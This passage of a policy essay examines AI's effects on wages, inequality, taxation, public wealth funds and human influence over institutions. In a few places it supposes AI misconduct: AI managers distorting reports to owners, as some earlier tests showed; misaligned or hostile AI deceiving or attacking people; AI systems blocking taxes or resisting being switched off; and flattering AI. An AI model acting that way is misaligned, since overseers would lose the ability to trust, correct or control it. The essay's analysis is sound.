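| Setting interest rates | AI advises | Tests show that AI can predict committees, not that it sets better rates |
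| Designing taxes | AI proposes options for small trials | The evidence comes from simulations and small games |
| Dividing up a budget | AI estimates costs and effects | Most of the choice is between competing goals |
| Choosing the goals | People decide | Better predictions can't settle whose interests should count for more |

Simple formulas already set some public spending. US Social Security payments, for example, have risen automatically with consumer prices since 1975. Congress chose the goal and can change the formula, and anyone can check the calculation. None of this would be true of an AI system that set a whole budget unless people designed it that way.

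Setting interest rates is the most plausible task to delegate further to AI, because the goal is fairly clear and there is only one main instrument. But there is little reason to hurry, because rate-setting committees have weeks between meetings and don't need AI to make decisions faster than people can check them.

A central bank could gather better evidence by publishing an AI's recommended rate before each meeting. If the bank's committee met eight times a year and disagreed with the AI at a quarter of the meetings, there would be only 20 disagreements in a decade. Economists would still argue about which side had been right, because only the committee's rate would have taken effect. The AI's inflation forecasts would be easier to judge, since the bank could compare each one with actual inflation.

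## Wages, ownership and human influence after automation

People can set the goals for AI only if they have some power over the institutions that use it. Much of that power comes from work, which provides most people's income and gives employers and governments a reason to care what workers want. AI that could do most human work might take away both that income and that reason.

### Whether pay rises or collapses

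In Korinek and Suh's model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can. The model divides work into tiny tasks and assumes that machines first take over those that need the least computing. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

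Automation affects pay in two opposite ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises pay, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers it. Investment helps workers, because more machines make the remaining human tasks scarce again. If machines do a share m of the tasks, and workers are still scarcer than machines, output is:

Y = A / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L)

The table uses Korinek and Suh's starting values, with capital, output and pay all set to 100 at the start.

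| Case | Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 61% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| Fast automation, no new capital | 80% | 100 | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| The same automation, four times the capital | 80% | 400 | 313 | 255 | 53% |
| Full automation, four times the capital | 100% | 400 | 454 | 36 | 5% |

In the third case, pay more than doubles even though workers' share of income falls. In the last case, output is higher still, but pay collapses because a worker earns only as much as a machine that does the same work. With four times the capital, pay is already at its lowest level once machines can do about 95 percent of tasks.

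Korinek and Suh simulated four possible futures:

| Scenario | What happens to pay |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Pay and output both grow by about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Pay rises slightly, then collapses before full automation, while output growth settles at 18% a year |
| Machines can do everything within five years | Pay collapses after about three years |
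| A burst of automation, then slow progress on the hardest tasks | Pay collapses, then starts to recover around year nine |

In this model, faster automation is good for workers only up to a point. If machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, pay eventually grows by 18 percent a year. If they take over 12 percent, pay grows by only 12 percent a year, and if they take over more than 18 percent, pay collapses.

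These thresholds are high because people in the model eventually save 56 percent of output. If they saved 25 percent, capital would eventually grow by only 2.5 percent a year, and pay would collapse if automation were any faster than that. The historical rate of automation that Jones and Tonetti estimated, 1.7 percent, is slightly below this lower threshold.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. If they account for 10 percent of income and their supply is fixed, wages peak after about ten years even at the slowest rate of automation in the table. AI that speeds up research improves the outlook and raises all incomes. A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing, though output would be somewhat lower.

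### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay. Restrepo, who joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025, distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which need not. In the paper, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and may leave some of the supplementary work entirely to them.

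In both kinds of work, pay can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. Suppose the chips needed to replace an accountant could earn $60,000 a year in other uses. An employer would then pay an accountant at most $60,000 a year.

An economy with 100 such workers pays $6 million in wages. If its chips also earn $6 million, workers receive half of all income. With ten times as many chips, they receive 9 percent, and with a hundred times as many, 1 percent. Each worker still earns $60,000, so if they earned $50,000 before AI, they are 20 percent better off even as workers' share of income approaches zero.

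Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay cannot fall below its level before AI. If people worked in a zone without AI, they would produce as much as they did before AI existed, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside the zone.

This assumes that the zone needs nothing scarce except people. But it would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy, as Restrepo acknowledges, and for buildings and machines. That could matter a lot. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation leaves workers earning exactly what they would if machines had never existed, which is 36 percent of their starting pay. The two results are therefore compatible, but Restrepo's guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Restrepo expects any losses to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

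How automation unfolds also affects workers' pay. If a shortage of chips holds back automation, Restrepo finds that workers move gradually from one task to the next and total pay keeps rising. If chips are plentiful and better algorithms arrive in jumps, some workers suddenly lose much of their pay while others temporarily earn a large premium.

### How much redistribution a larger economy would need

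Governments could make up for lost pay, and faster growth would make this cheaper. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, assumes an economy that would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and pay workers 60 percent of its income. It calculates how much money workers as a group would need after ten years to be as well off as they would have been without AI.

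| View of AI | Yearly growth | Labour share after ten years | Share workers would need | Transfer, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few tasks | 2.1% | 56.6% | 59% | 2.7% |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | 49% | None |
| AI displaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 28% | 5.3% |

The transfer in the last row is surprisingly small for an economy where workers get less than a quarter of all income. Even if they earned nothing, the transfer would be 28 percent of GDP after ten years and 13 percent after 20. But if growth stayed at 2 percent and the labour share halved, the transfer would be 30 percent of GDP, with no extra output to pay for it.

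These totals don't show the large differences between workers. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total pay barely changes, but restoring the pay of cognitive occupations alone would cost about 9 percent of GDP. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks this figure makes the problem look too hard, because over ten years many accountants will retire and young people will choose other jobs. Governments could also tax consumption instead of wages. If workers receive 45 percent of income and do about the same share of the spending, each dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption saves them 55 cents.

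Tabarrok also points out that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020. That shows governments can pay out large sums quickly, though they did so in an emergency that most people expected to be temporary.

Tabarrok's benchmark is modest, because it only keeps workers' incomes where they would have been without AI. If workers received only that much, 20 years of 10 percent growth would leave owners of capital with almost ten times the income they would have had without AI. Governments would also need a source of tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that advanced economies rely heavily on taxing labour income, which AI may erode just as the need for redistribution is greatest.

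### Who would own the machines

If most income goes to capital, inequality depends mainly on who owns it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past because when the rich bought more machines, each machine earned less and workers became more valuable, which limited inequality. Under full automation, inequality would no longer be limited in this way.

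Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. Many others own little except a house, which can't be used to make chips or robots. If nearly all income came from capital, the coefficient for income might reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

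Differences in saving could then widen the gap indefinitely. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20 percent a year on it. One reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other 50 percent. After 50 years, the first family is about 33 times as rich as the second. Today a child of the poorer family could catch up by earning a high wage or starting a company, but in a fully automated economy neither would be possible without capital.

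Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades by giving their workers better equipment, but this would no longer help much if the equipment didn't need workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a high, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, could contain inequality.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that they jump to an extreme case. The labour share falls to zero only if machines can replace people perfectly in everything, or if capital keeps growing forever. Capital keeps growing only while new machines earn enough to cover their loss of value and give savers the return they want. Fast progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. If savers want 5 percent a year and a machine loses half its value in its first year, it has to earn 55 percent of its price that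 year.

Economic Forces also warns that taxing capital too early would hurt workers, because they earn more when there are more machines to work with. In Korinek and Suh's model, when machines can do 80 percent of tasks, pay is 255 if capital is plentiful and 44 if it is not.

The warning about timing seems right. The point about workers' share of income reaching zero matters less, because inequality could become extreme long before then. Economic Forces itself calls it plausible that capital's share could rise to 60 or 70 percent, and most of that income would go to the small part of the population that owns most of the stock.

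*Dos Capital*, another reply, argues that economic debates about AI often depend on unstated assumptions. One is that governments and courts will keep enforcing today's property rights. Shareholders who do no work and have no army own their shares only because these institutions enforce their ownership. Redistribution requires the same institutions to act for people who have no leverage over them.

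### How people could lose influence without anyone taking it

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
2. AI that can do people's work removes much of this need.
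3. Competition rewards companies and states that hand more work and decisions to AI.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. People with less income, for example, have less political influence with which to protect it.
5. People could therefore lose most of their influence, perhaps permanently, although nobody chose this.

The researcher Andrew Critch told an earlier version as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that manages staff better than people do, and those that hold back lose business. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and energy begin to trade mainly with each other, in what Critch calls a "production web". Countries with strict rules fall behind, so they relax those rules. People get cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm.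 Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. Making one company's AI safer would therefore not be enough, because another company could take its place. However, the retellings are not evidence that real competition would be as strong as the story assumes.

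Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) focuses on governments. It is named after the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil rather than taxes. A state funded by income from AI would similarly have less reason to educate people or keep them healthy.

### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

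Workers' bargaining power probably helped to spread democracy. Trammell and Patel describe the theory that industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, and that political power followed. If the theory is right, workers could lose their political power when they lose their economic power.

A government might have less incentive to meet workers' demands if automation makes it less reliant on taxes on wages. Suppose it gets 80 percent of its revenue from these taxes, and half of all workers strike for a month. It loses 40 percent of that month's revenue. If only 5 percent of its revenue comes from these taxes, it loses 2.5 percent and can wait for the strikers to give up.

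But people without economic power often do well. Most pensioners in rich countries don't work, yet they receive large public transfers, and politicians compete for their votes. Norway was a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it stayed one. Its government put much of the oil revenue into a public fund. These cases show that law, habit and voting can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need.

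Pensioners and Norway are weaker evidence about a fully automated economy, because no known state has been able to do without the work of almost all its people at once. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and people still staff the police, the army and the tax office. Norway needs its people's work for most of its economy.

Norway's experience suggests that timing matters, because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, while many states that suffered from the resource curse had weak ones. Countries are in a better position if they decide how to share income from AI while workers can still strike than if they wait.

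Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of labour's importance, though not by default. People might keep power in ways unrelated to production, just as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit can go to a gym. Trammell and Patel mention one such source of power, the ability to do damage, which AI may spread widely. Relying on it to sustain democracy would be dangerous, because people who could threaten the state could also threaten each other.

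### Whether AI would remove the need for people

How much bargaining power people lose depends on how complete automation is. If people still do a few essential tasks and capital is plentiful, those workers could become more powerful, just as their pay rises in Korinek and Suh's model. For example, a small group of electricians who could shut down every data centre would have a lot of influence, but other people might not share it.

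The work of soldiers, police and officials may matter most politically. Governments have often fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds. Trammell and Patel note that revolutions could become much easier to suppress if a ruling elite had robots that obeyed its orders. In late 2026, robots were nowhere near replacing an army, so governments still needed many people's cooperation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did a fifth of essential tasks, much of the argument would fail. This objection is about whether such AI will arrive, and doesn't show what would happen to people's influence if it did.

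### Whether competition forces people to give up control

Competition clearly rewards companies for letting AI do work that it does better and more cheaply, but it is less clear that competition takes the benefits away from people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that an owner could let AI run a company without supervision and still collect the profits. The market does not require AI systems to own the company. Handing over decisions could even leave people better off if the AI is competent and pursues what they want.

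Reinvestment creates a subtler pressure. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size and each earn 30 percent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other pays a fifth of its profits to shareholders, who spend the money. After 20 years the first is about 2.6 times as large. If this continued, companies that spent little on people would control a growing share of the economy.

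A large company that pays no dividends still has owners who can change its policy, and governments can tax it, so that outcome isn't inevitable. Rival states would find the pressure hardest to resist. A country that diverted a fifth of its output from military and industrial growth to its citizens might fear falling behind one that didn't.

How much control owners keep depends heavily on whether the AI does what they want. Owners can notice when a policy stops serving them if AI managers reliably report what they are doing. But if the managers distort the truth, as AI systems did in some earlier tests, owners may have legal control without knowing how to use it. Davidson accepts that competition becomes much more dangerous in that case, and thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on such misaligned AI or end with a few people in control.

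### Whether owners and voters would keep control

If AI systems don't earn wages, all income from capital goes to the humans who own it. If they do earn wages, Davidson argues, governments could tax more than half of that income and give the revenue to people. Politicians and company heads would also keep their formal powers and have a strong incentive to use AI to warn them before they lost control. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power by accident.

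This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but most people could still lose theirs. Davidson agrees that the same pressures could leave power with a small number of owners, executives and officials. He guesses that total disempowerment with AI that does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

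Voters outnumber owners, so they could in principle vote for high taxes on capital. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier in some ways than it is today, because governments wouldn't need to reward hard work and many people consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages. But capital can move abroad more easily than workers can. If investments earn 100 percent a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country can, within a year, have twice as much there as in the high-tax country. At 5 percent, this takes most of a decade.

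Davidson also expects people to respond to problems as they appear, because the process is gradual. That worked for some earlier harms, such as industrial pollution, but in those cases people could use strikes and votes to demand change. If they are losing that influence, each year of delay leaves them less able to demand it. They would have many elections in which to respond if automation took 50 years, but only one or two if it took five.

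### Whether loyal AI would restore the balance

People might keep their influence if everyone had an AI system that represented them faithfully. Each system could read every bill before parliament, tell its owner which ones would harm them, and object on their behalf. Few voters now have time to read even one bill, so AI could make oversight of governments and companies much better.

Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces expensive lawyers, but they are still human, and a clever opponent can sometimes beat them. A cheap AI model might have no chance against the best model running on thousands of chips.

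The bargaining experiment at Anthropic supports part of this reply, because people with the weaker model got worse prices and mostly didn't notice. But it compared individual trades over used goods. Courts and parliaments have rules that limit how much a stronger party can gain, and a weak case may lose no matter how good the lawyer is.

Coordination is the harder problem, because a company can give all its AI systems one goal and let them share everything they know, whereas millions of personal representatives would work for people who disagree. The company might win even if both sides had equally capable models. A reader of Kulveit's post countered that AI representatives could negotiate with each other far better than people can, so citizens would gain too. Nobody has tested this on a large scale. Kulveit still thinks such representatives would help alongside a state designed to protect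 citizens' influence.

People would also have to want AI that tells them the truth. Davidson expects those who choose flattering or addictive AI to do visibly worse, so that others learn from their mistakes. He also sketches a less hopeful version in which most people prefer AI that plays down the problem and dismiss warnings from anyone who uses a more honest system. Social media gives some reason to worry, since many people keep using services they say are bad for them.

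### Signs that people are losing influence

The labour share alone is a poor measure of human influence, because workers can earn more even as it falls. How institutions treat people whose work they no longer need would be more direct evidence.

| What to measure | Sign of lost influence | Sign of lasting influence |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending on people in heavily automated regions | It falls relative to national income as their work loses value | It holds steady or rises |
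| Government decisions that most voters oppose | They become more common and survive elections | Elections reverse them |
| Companies that keep people in charge of major decisions | They lose customers even when their products are as good | They survive, or owners take back control when they want to |
| What companies do with their profits | Reinvestment grows while household income stagnates | Households receive a steady share through dividends or taxes |
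| Attempts to switch off or replace an AI system | They fail because too much depends on it | They succeed at an acceptable cost |

Each of these could have other causes. An ageing population might change public spending, for example, and companies reinvest more during any investment boom. To help separate AI's effect from these causes, researchers could compare two regions that had similar politics but where AI replaced workers much faster in one, and check whether that region's residents later got worse schools and hospitals.

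The last row is the easiest to test deliberately. A tax office that relies on AI could run one department without AI for a week each year and publish what went wrong. If that week became more expensive every year, people would be losing the ability to resume the work, even if officials still had the legal right to do so.

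## Who designs the economic institutions afterwards

If AI did most of the work, people would need new rules for sharing what it produced. The rules would have to specify who owns the AI systems, chips and robots, how people without wages get an income, what governments tax, whether AI systems may own property or make contracts, and how later generations can change these rules. These decisions affect each other. For example, if AI systems could own property, a tax on what people spend would miss part of the economy's income.

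### Who could write the rules

| Designer | Authority | Knowledge | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | They can pass laws and set taxes, and voters can replace them | They hear what voters want but know little about AI | Re-election and donors |
| AI companies | They control only their own shares and products | They know the most about what the next models can do | Profit, and rules that suit them |
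| International bodies | They can do only what governments agree to | They can compare many countries | Mostly those of their most powerful members |
| Citizens' assemblies | They usually only advise | Members know their own lives and learn from experts | Members don't need to win elections |
| AI systems | None, unless people grant it | They can read every proposal and simulate its effects | These depend on training and on who controls the system |

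Countries can combine these. In 2017 an assembly of 99 randomly chosen Irish citizens recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion. Parliament then called a referendum, and about two thirds of voters approved the change. A similar assembly on AI could question AI companies about their next models without giving the companies a vote.

### Owning the machines or receiving the income

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control they would give citizens over capital:

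- **Basic income:** The government pays everyone cash. Citizens influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them.
- **A public wealth fund:** The state owns shares and passes on the dividends. It can vote as a shareholder, and the dividends keep coming if a company moves abroad.
- **Basic capital:** Each citizen owns shares directly.
- **Basic capital with "kill switches":** Each citizen can also shut down some of the machines, much as workers can now strike.

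Trammell and Ho admit that the last idea might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly. They include it because a basic income relies on the state continuing to pay people whose work it no longer needs.

People could use a basic income to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho suggest three reasons to give them shares instead of cash. People might save too little, concentrated ownership could give a few people too much political power, and large funds can invest more cheaply than individuals. But basic capital protects people only while they keep it. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling the companies.

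### What a public fund could pay

Alaska set up a fund in 1976 to invest some of its oil revenue. In 2023 it paid $1,312 to every resident, including children, according to Fortune (2024). Norway's much larger fund instead helps pay for a welfare state, as Prospect notes.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give Americans half of the largest AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could start by paying out 5 percent of its value each year. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a much smaller version, in which leading AI companies would each give a US fund 5 percent of their shares, as Moon (2026) reported for the technology site Engadget.

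The table assumes that both plans cover the same companies, that each fund pays out 5 percent a year, and that 340 million people share the money equally.

| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 5 percent | $0.7 trillion | $103 |
| Sanders's 50 percent | $7 trillion | $1,029 |
| A fund large enough to pay $1,000 a month | $82 trillion | $12,000 |

Even a fund that owned half of the biggest AI companies would therefore pay each American less than Alaska's fund paid in 2023. The Sanders fund would have to grow about twelvefold for its payments to replace a modest wage. That could happen if AI transformed the economy, which is also when people would most need the money. If AI didn't, the payments would stay small, but most people would still have jobs.

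Taxes on AI profits could also pay for a basic income. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income in an AI-Automated Economy* (2025) calculates how productive AI would have to be to fund payments worth 11 percent of GDP, or roughly $10,000 a year for each American. If AI created no new jobs, it would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation. Raising the public share of AI profits from 15 to about 33 percent would halve the required productivity.

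Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever its regulators delayed one of the company's models. Norway limits this problem by investing its sovereign wealth fund abroad, but a US government that owned shares in American AI companies could not avoid it.

### What governments have done so far

By December 2026 the United States had taken small steps towards broader ownership. A 2025 law created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 to 2028. If the $1,000 grows by 7 percent a year, it will be worth about $3,400 when the child turns 18. Anthropic notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the accounts can hold only index funds, which track a whole market.

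The government has also taken stakes in Intel and IBM. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that in June President Trump planned to discuss public shareholdings with AI companies, but that there was no legal mechanism for giving Americans such shares. Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support owning stock in AI companies. But income from the government's existing shares is not set aside for a specific purpose, and no rule would direct income from AI shares to people who lost work (Fortune, 2026). Owning shares therefore wouldn't help displaced workers unless Congress also passed a law about how to spend the income.

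### Taking shares from their present owners

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from what millions of people wrote, so the public should share the gains. Defenders of existing property rights can reply that investors put up the money and took the risk, and that a government which takes half of one industry may later take half of another.

Even people who care only about workers' incomes have some reason to accept the reply. If investors see a 10 percent chance each year of losing half their shares, they expect to lose 5 percent of their investment a year. They would then build fewer data centres and robots, and the public's half would be worth less.

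Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, accept that a surprise tax on existing capital would be efficient in theory, because the machines already exist. They consider it impractical because the government couldn't credibly promise never to repeat it. A government can avoid this problem by buying shares with tax revenue, though it has to raise that revenue. Companies could also adopt a windfall clause, a voluntary promise to share exceptionally high profits, though such a promise is harder to keep once the profits arrive than to make beforehand.

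### What to tax when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes for two stages. In the first, when AI does most of the work but people still consume most of what it produces, they recommend that governments rely mainly on taxing consumption. With a 25 percent tax on spending, someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 and pays $20 in tax. That has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages and a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Owners of AI companies pay the tax when they spend, but it doesn't reduce the reward for investing.

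Most rich countries already have a suitable tax, the value-added tax. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) reports that all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have one except the United States.

Governments could also heavily tax what economists call rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to go ahead with a project. If an investor would have built a data centre for a return of 8 percent but earns 30 percent because there is little competition, a tax on the other 22 points wouldn't have stopped the project. But such profits are hard to tell apart from those of an occasional big success that makes up for many failures.

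Many proposals for taxing AI itself fit into the same framework. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the tokens (short pieces of text that an AI model reads or writes) that a household buys, but not those that a company uses to design a drug, because taxing businesses' inputs makes production less efficient. They are also wary of taxing chips or robots at this stage, since that discourages investment.

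*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about taxing automation. Suppose one of ten shops can save $10,000 a year by replacing a worker with AI, but the worker's lost spending costs the ten shops $15,000 in profits. That shop bears only $1,500 of the loss, so it replaces the worker even though the ten shops together lose $5,000. A $13,500 tax on replacing the worker would stop it. In the paper's model, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem, while a basic income or a tax on capital income does not change firms' incentive to automate too much.

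This argument depends on the saved wages not returning as demand in some other way. If owners spent or invested the money, demand would fall much less, and a tax that high would block some useful automation.

### Taxing AI that keeps its own earnings

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems or a few very rich owners reinvest most of what AI produces, so consumption taxes miss it. Governments would then have to tax AI's capital directly and decide how much to take now and how much to leave to grow.

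Suppose AI capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, so that 100 units become 120 in the first year. An annual 4 percent tax on the capital gives people 4.8 units in the first year and leaves the capital growing by about 15 percent a year. A 10 percent tax gives them 12 units in the first year but slows growth to 8 percent. After about 14 years, the lower tax brings in more each year.

In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 percent. It doesn't depend on how fast AI grows, but this result assumes that people are fairly willing to wait for consumption. If they are less willing, which is more realistic, and growth before tax is the same 20 percent, the best rate is about 11 percent.

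### Plans from the AI companies

In its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) matches policies to three levels of US unemployment:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for everyone, which could hold shares in AI companies; training grants; extra pay for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs; tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
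| About 10 percent | Unemployment benefits that automatically last longer; payments for people who have used up their benefits; rules that slow displacement at all firms alike |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes, with a basic income and public wealth funds among the options for research |

The framework is most specific about moderate disruption. For the most severe disruption, Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies", though it names taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as candidates. It says it is willing to pay its fair share, and it has committed $200 million to research on economic policies and $150 million to a fellowship programme.

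Unemployment may be a poor trigger for the strongest measures. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, the labour share falls to 45 percent, but overall unemployment is 12 percent, below the peaks of 1933 and 2020, so the framework's highest level would not yet apply. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages and the labour share, and a law could use them as additional triggers.

In April, OpenAI published a 13-page paper proposing a public wealth fund, partly funded by AI companies, that would pay returns directly to citizens. The paper also proposes safety nets that expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund, and a four-day week* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and leaves the choice between them to the democratic process. By June, the company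 had received more than 400 responses.

At Google DeepMind, Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, assess eleven policies in an essay dated July. They use four criteria:

- **Agency and democratic empowerment**, or how much say people keep.
- **Welfare and resilience**, or how well people can live and withstand shocks.
- **Durability across scenarios**, or whether the policy suits several possible futures.
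- **Feasibility and implementation**, or whether governments could introduce and run it.

No policy is likely to do best on all four. Longer unemployment benefits are easy to introduce because the offices to run them already exist, but they give people no say over AI companies and make less sense if the jobs never come back. The essay appears on the site of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's essays don't represent Google's official view.

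All three companies have an interest in the rules they discuss. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that OpenAI published its paper while facing rising competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A plan for sharing enormous future profits also implies to investors that those profits will come. But some of the ideas would cost the companies money. Anthropic acknowledges that taxes on tokens or computing power would reduce its revenue, and still says they deserve serious study.

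Company proposals can also seem firmer than they are. Senator Sanders writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that Anthropic "proposed" national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic had listed the funds among nine ideas for further study and said the ideas were not necessarily its own positions.

Legislators can use such proposals without relying on the companies' judgement of them. They could ask for the data behind each one and compare it with independent work, such as Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), which groups policies for workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts".

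### Whether AI should design the institutions

The argument for letting AI design the institutions runs roughly as follows:

1. An automated economy will need complicated rules, and bad ones could do great harm.
2. Good rules require accurate predictions of how people, companies and AI systems will respond.
3. AI will become better than people at making these predictions.
4. So AI should design the rules.

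The conclusion doesn't follow because someone still has to choose the aims, as with central planning and taxes. In an early example, a separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, used an automated system of several AI agents to assess 24 policies. The paper recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes. If the full payment were $12,000 and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone with no earnings would get $12,000, someone earning $10,000 would get $7,000, and payments would stop at $24,000 of earnings.

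AI can calculate what such a policy would cost and estimate how many people would work less. But how policies rank depends on what counts as success. Suppose that AI agents score two policies out of ten:

| Policy | Welfare | Agency | Durability | Feasibility | Total | Total if agency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | 9 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 26 | 30 |
| Shares for everyone | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 25 | 34 |

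Cash wins if all four criteria count equally, and shares win if agency counts double. An AI system could ask citizens how much each criterion should count, but it would still need a rule for combining their answers, and the choice of rule can change which option wins.

The third premise is also less certain here than for most tasks. AI can learn to write software from millions of working programs, but nobody has data from a fully automated economy, and an AI's simulations can contain the same mistaken assumptions as a person's.

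AI could still do most of the drafting. It could find loopholes, translate a tax law into plain language and show who would gain or lose. An assembly or legislature could choose the aims first, ask models from several developers for competing drafts, and test each draft with AI systems instructed to exploit it. Anthropic expects society would need help from AI if most income no longer came from work. That help is safer if people can reject a draft and still get advice elsewhere.

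### Whether AI systems should own property

AI agents already make deals for people, and a company can let an AI manage everything it owns. In both cases the property belongs to people. Letting an AI system own assets and enforce contracts for itself would be a bigger change.

The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein made a safety argument for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). It runs roughly as follows:

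1. Some AI systems may have goals that differ from people's.
2. If people can switch off such a system or take whatever it makes, it has little to lose by deceiving or attacking them.
3. If it can own property and rely on contracts, it can get some of what it wants through trade.
4. Each side then has something to lose from a conflict.

An AI with its own money could also pay for damage it caused. If some AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, using them without giving them anything might be wrong.

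The safety argument is strongest while AI still needs what people offer. If AI could do everything people do, it might gain far less from trade than from taking the land and energy people own. Owning property could also give a hostile AI the means to attack, since it could legally hire people and buy computing power.

AI systems that can own capital could end up with most of the wealth, even if they are peaceful. Suppose that they own 1 percent of all capital, that all capital returns 20 percent a year, and that AI systems reinvest all of their returns while people reinvest half. AI systems would own half of all capital after about 53 years, without breaking any laws. A tax could slow this, but only if the AI systems lacked the power to block it.

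If an AI system that owns a million dollars makes a thousand copies of itself, the law also has to determine which copy owns the money and whether the others must honour its contracts.

Some benefits don't require AI systems to own property. Governments could make companies insure their AI agents, so that anyone the agents harm gets paid. An AI developer could also put money in a trust and promise to spend it on an AI system's requests, within limits, if the system reported its goals honestly. People could end a trial of such an arrangement if it went badly. Full property rights would be much harder to take back, because the AI owners might by then control things people depended on. The evidence so far supports small trials but not a general right to own property.

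### Countries without AI companies

The most valuable AI companies are in a few countries, and a national wealth fund shares their profits only with that nation's citizens. Sanders's argument that AI builds on the work of millions would apply just as well to people outside the United States whose writing helped train it.

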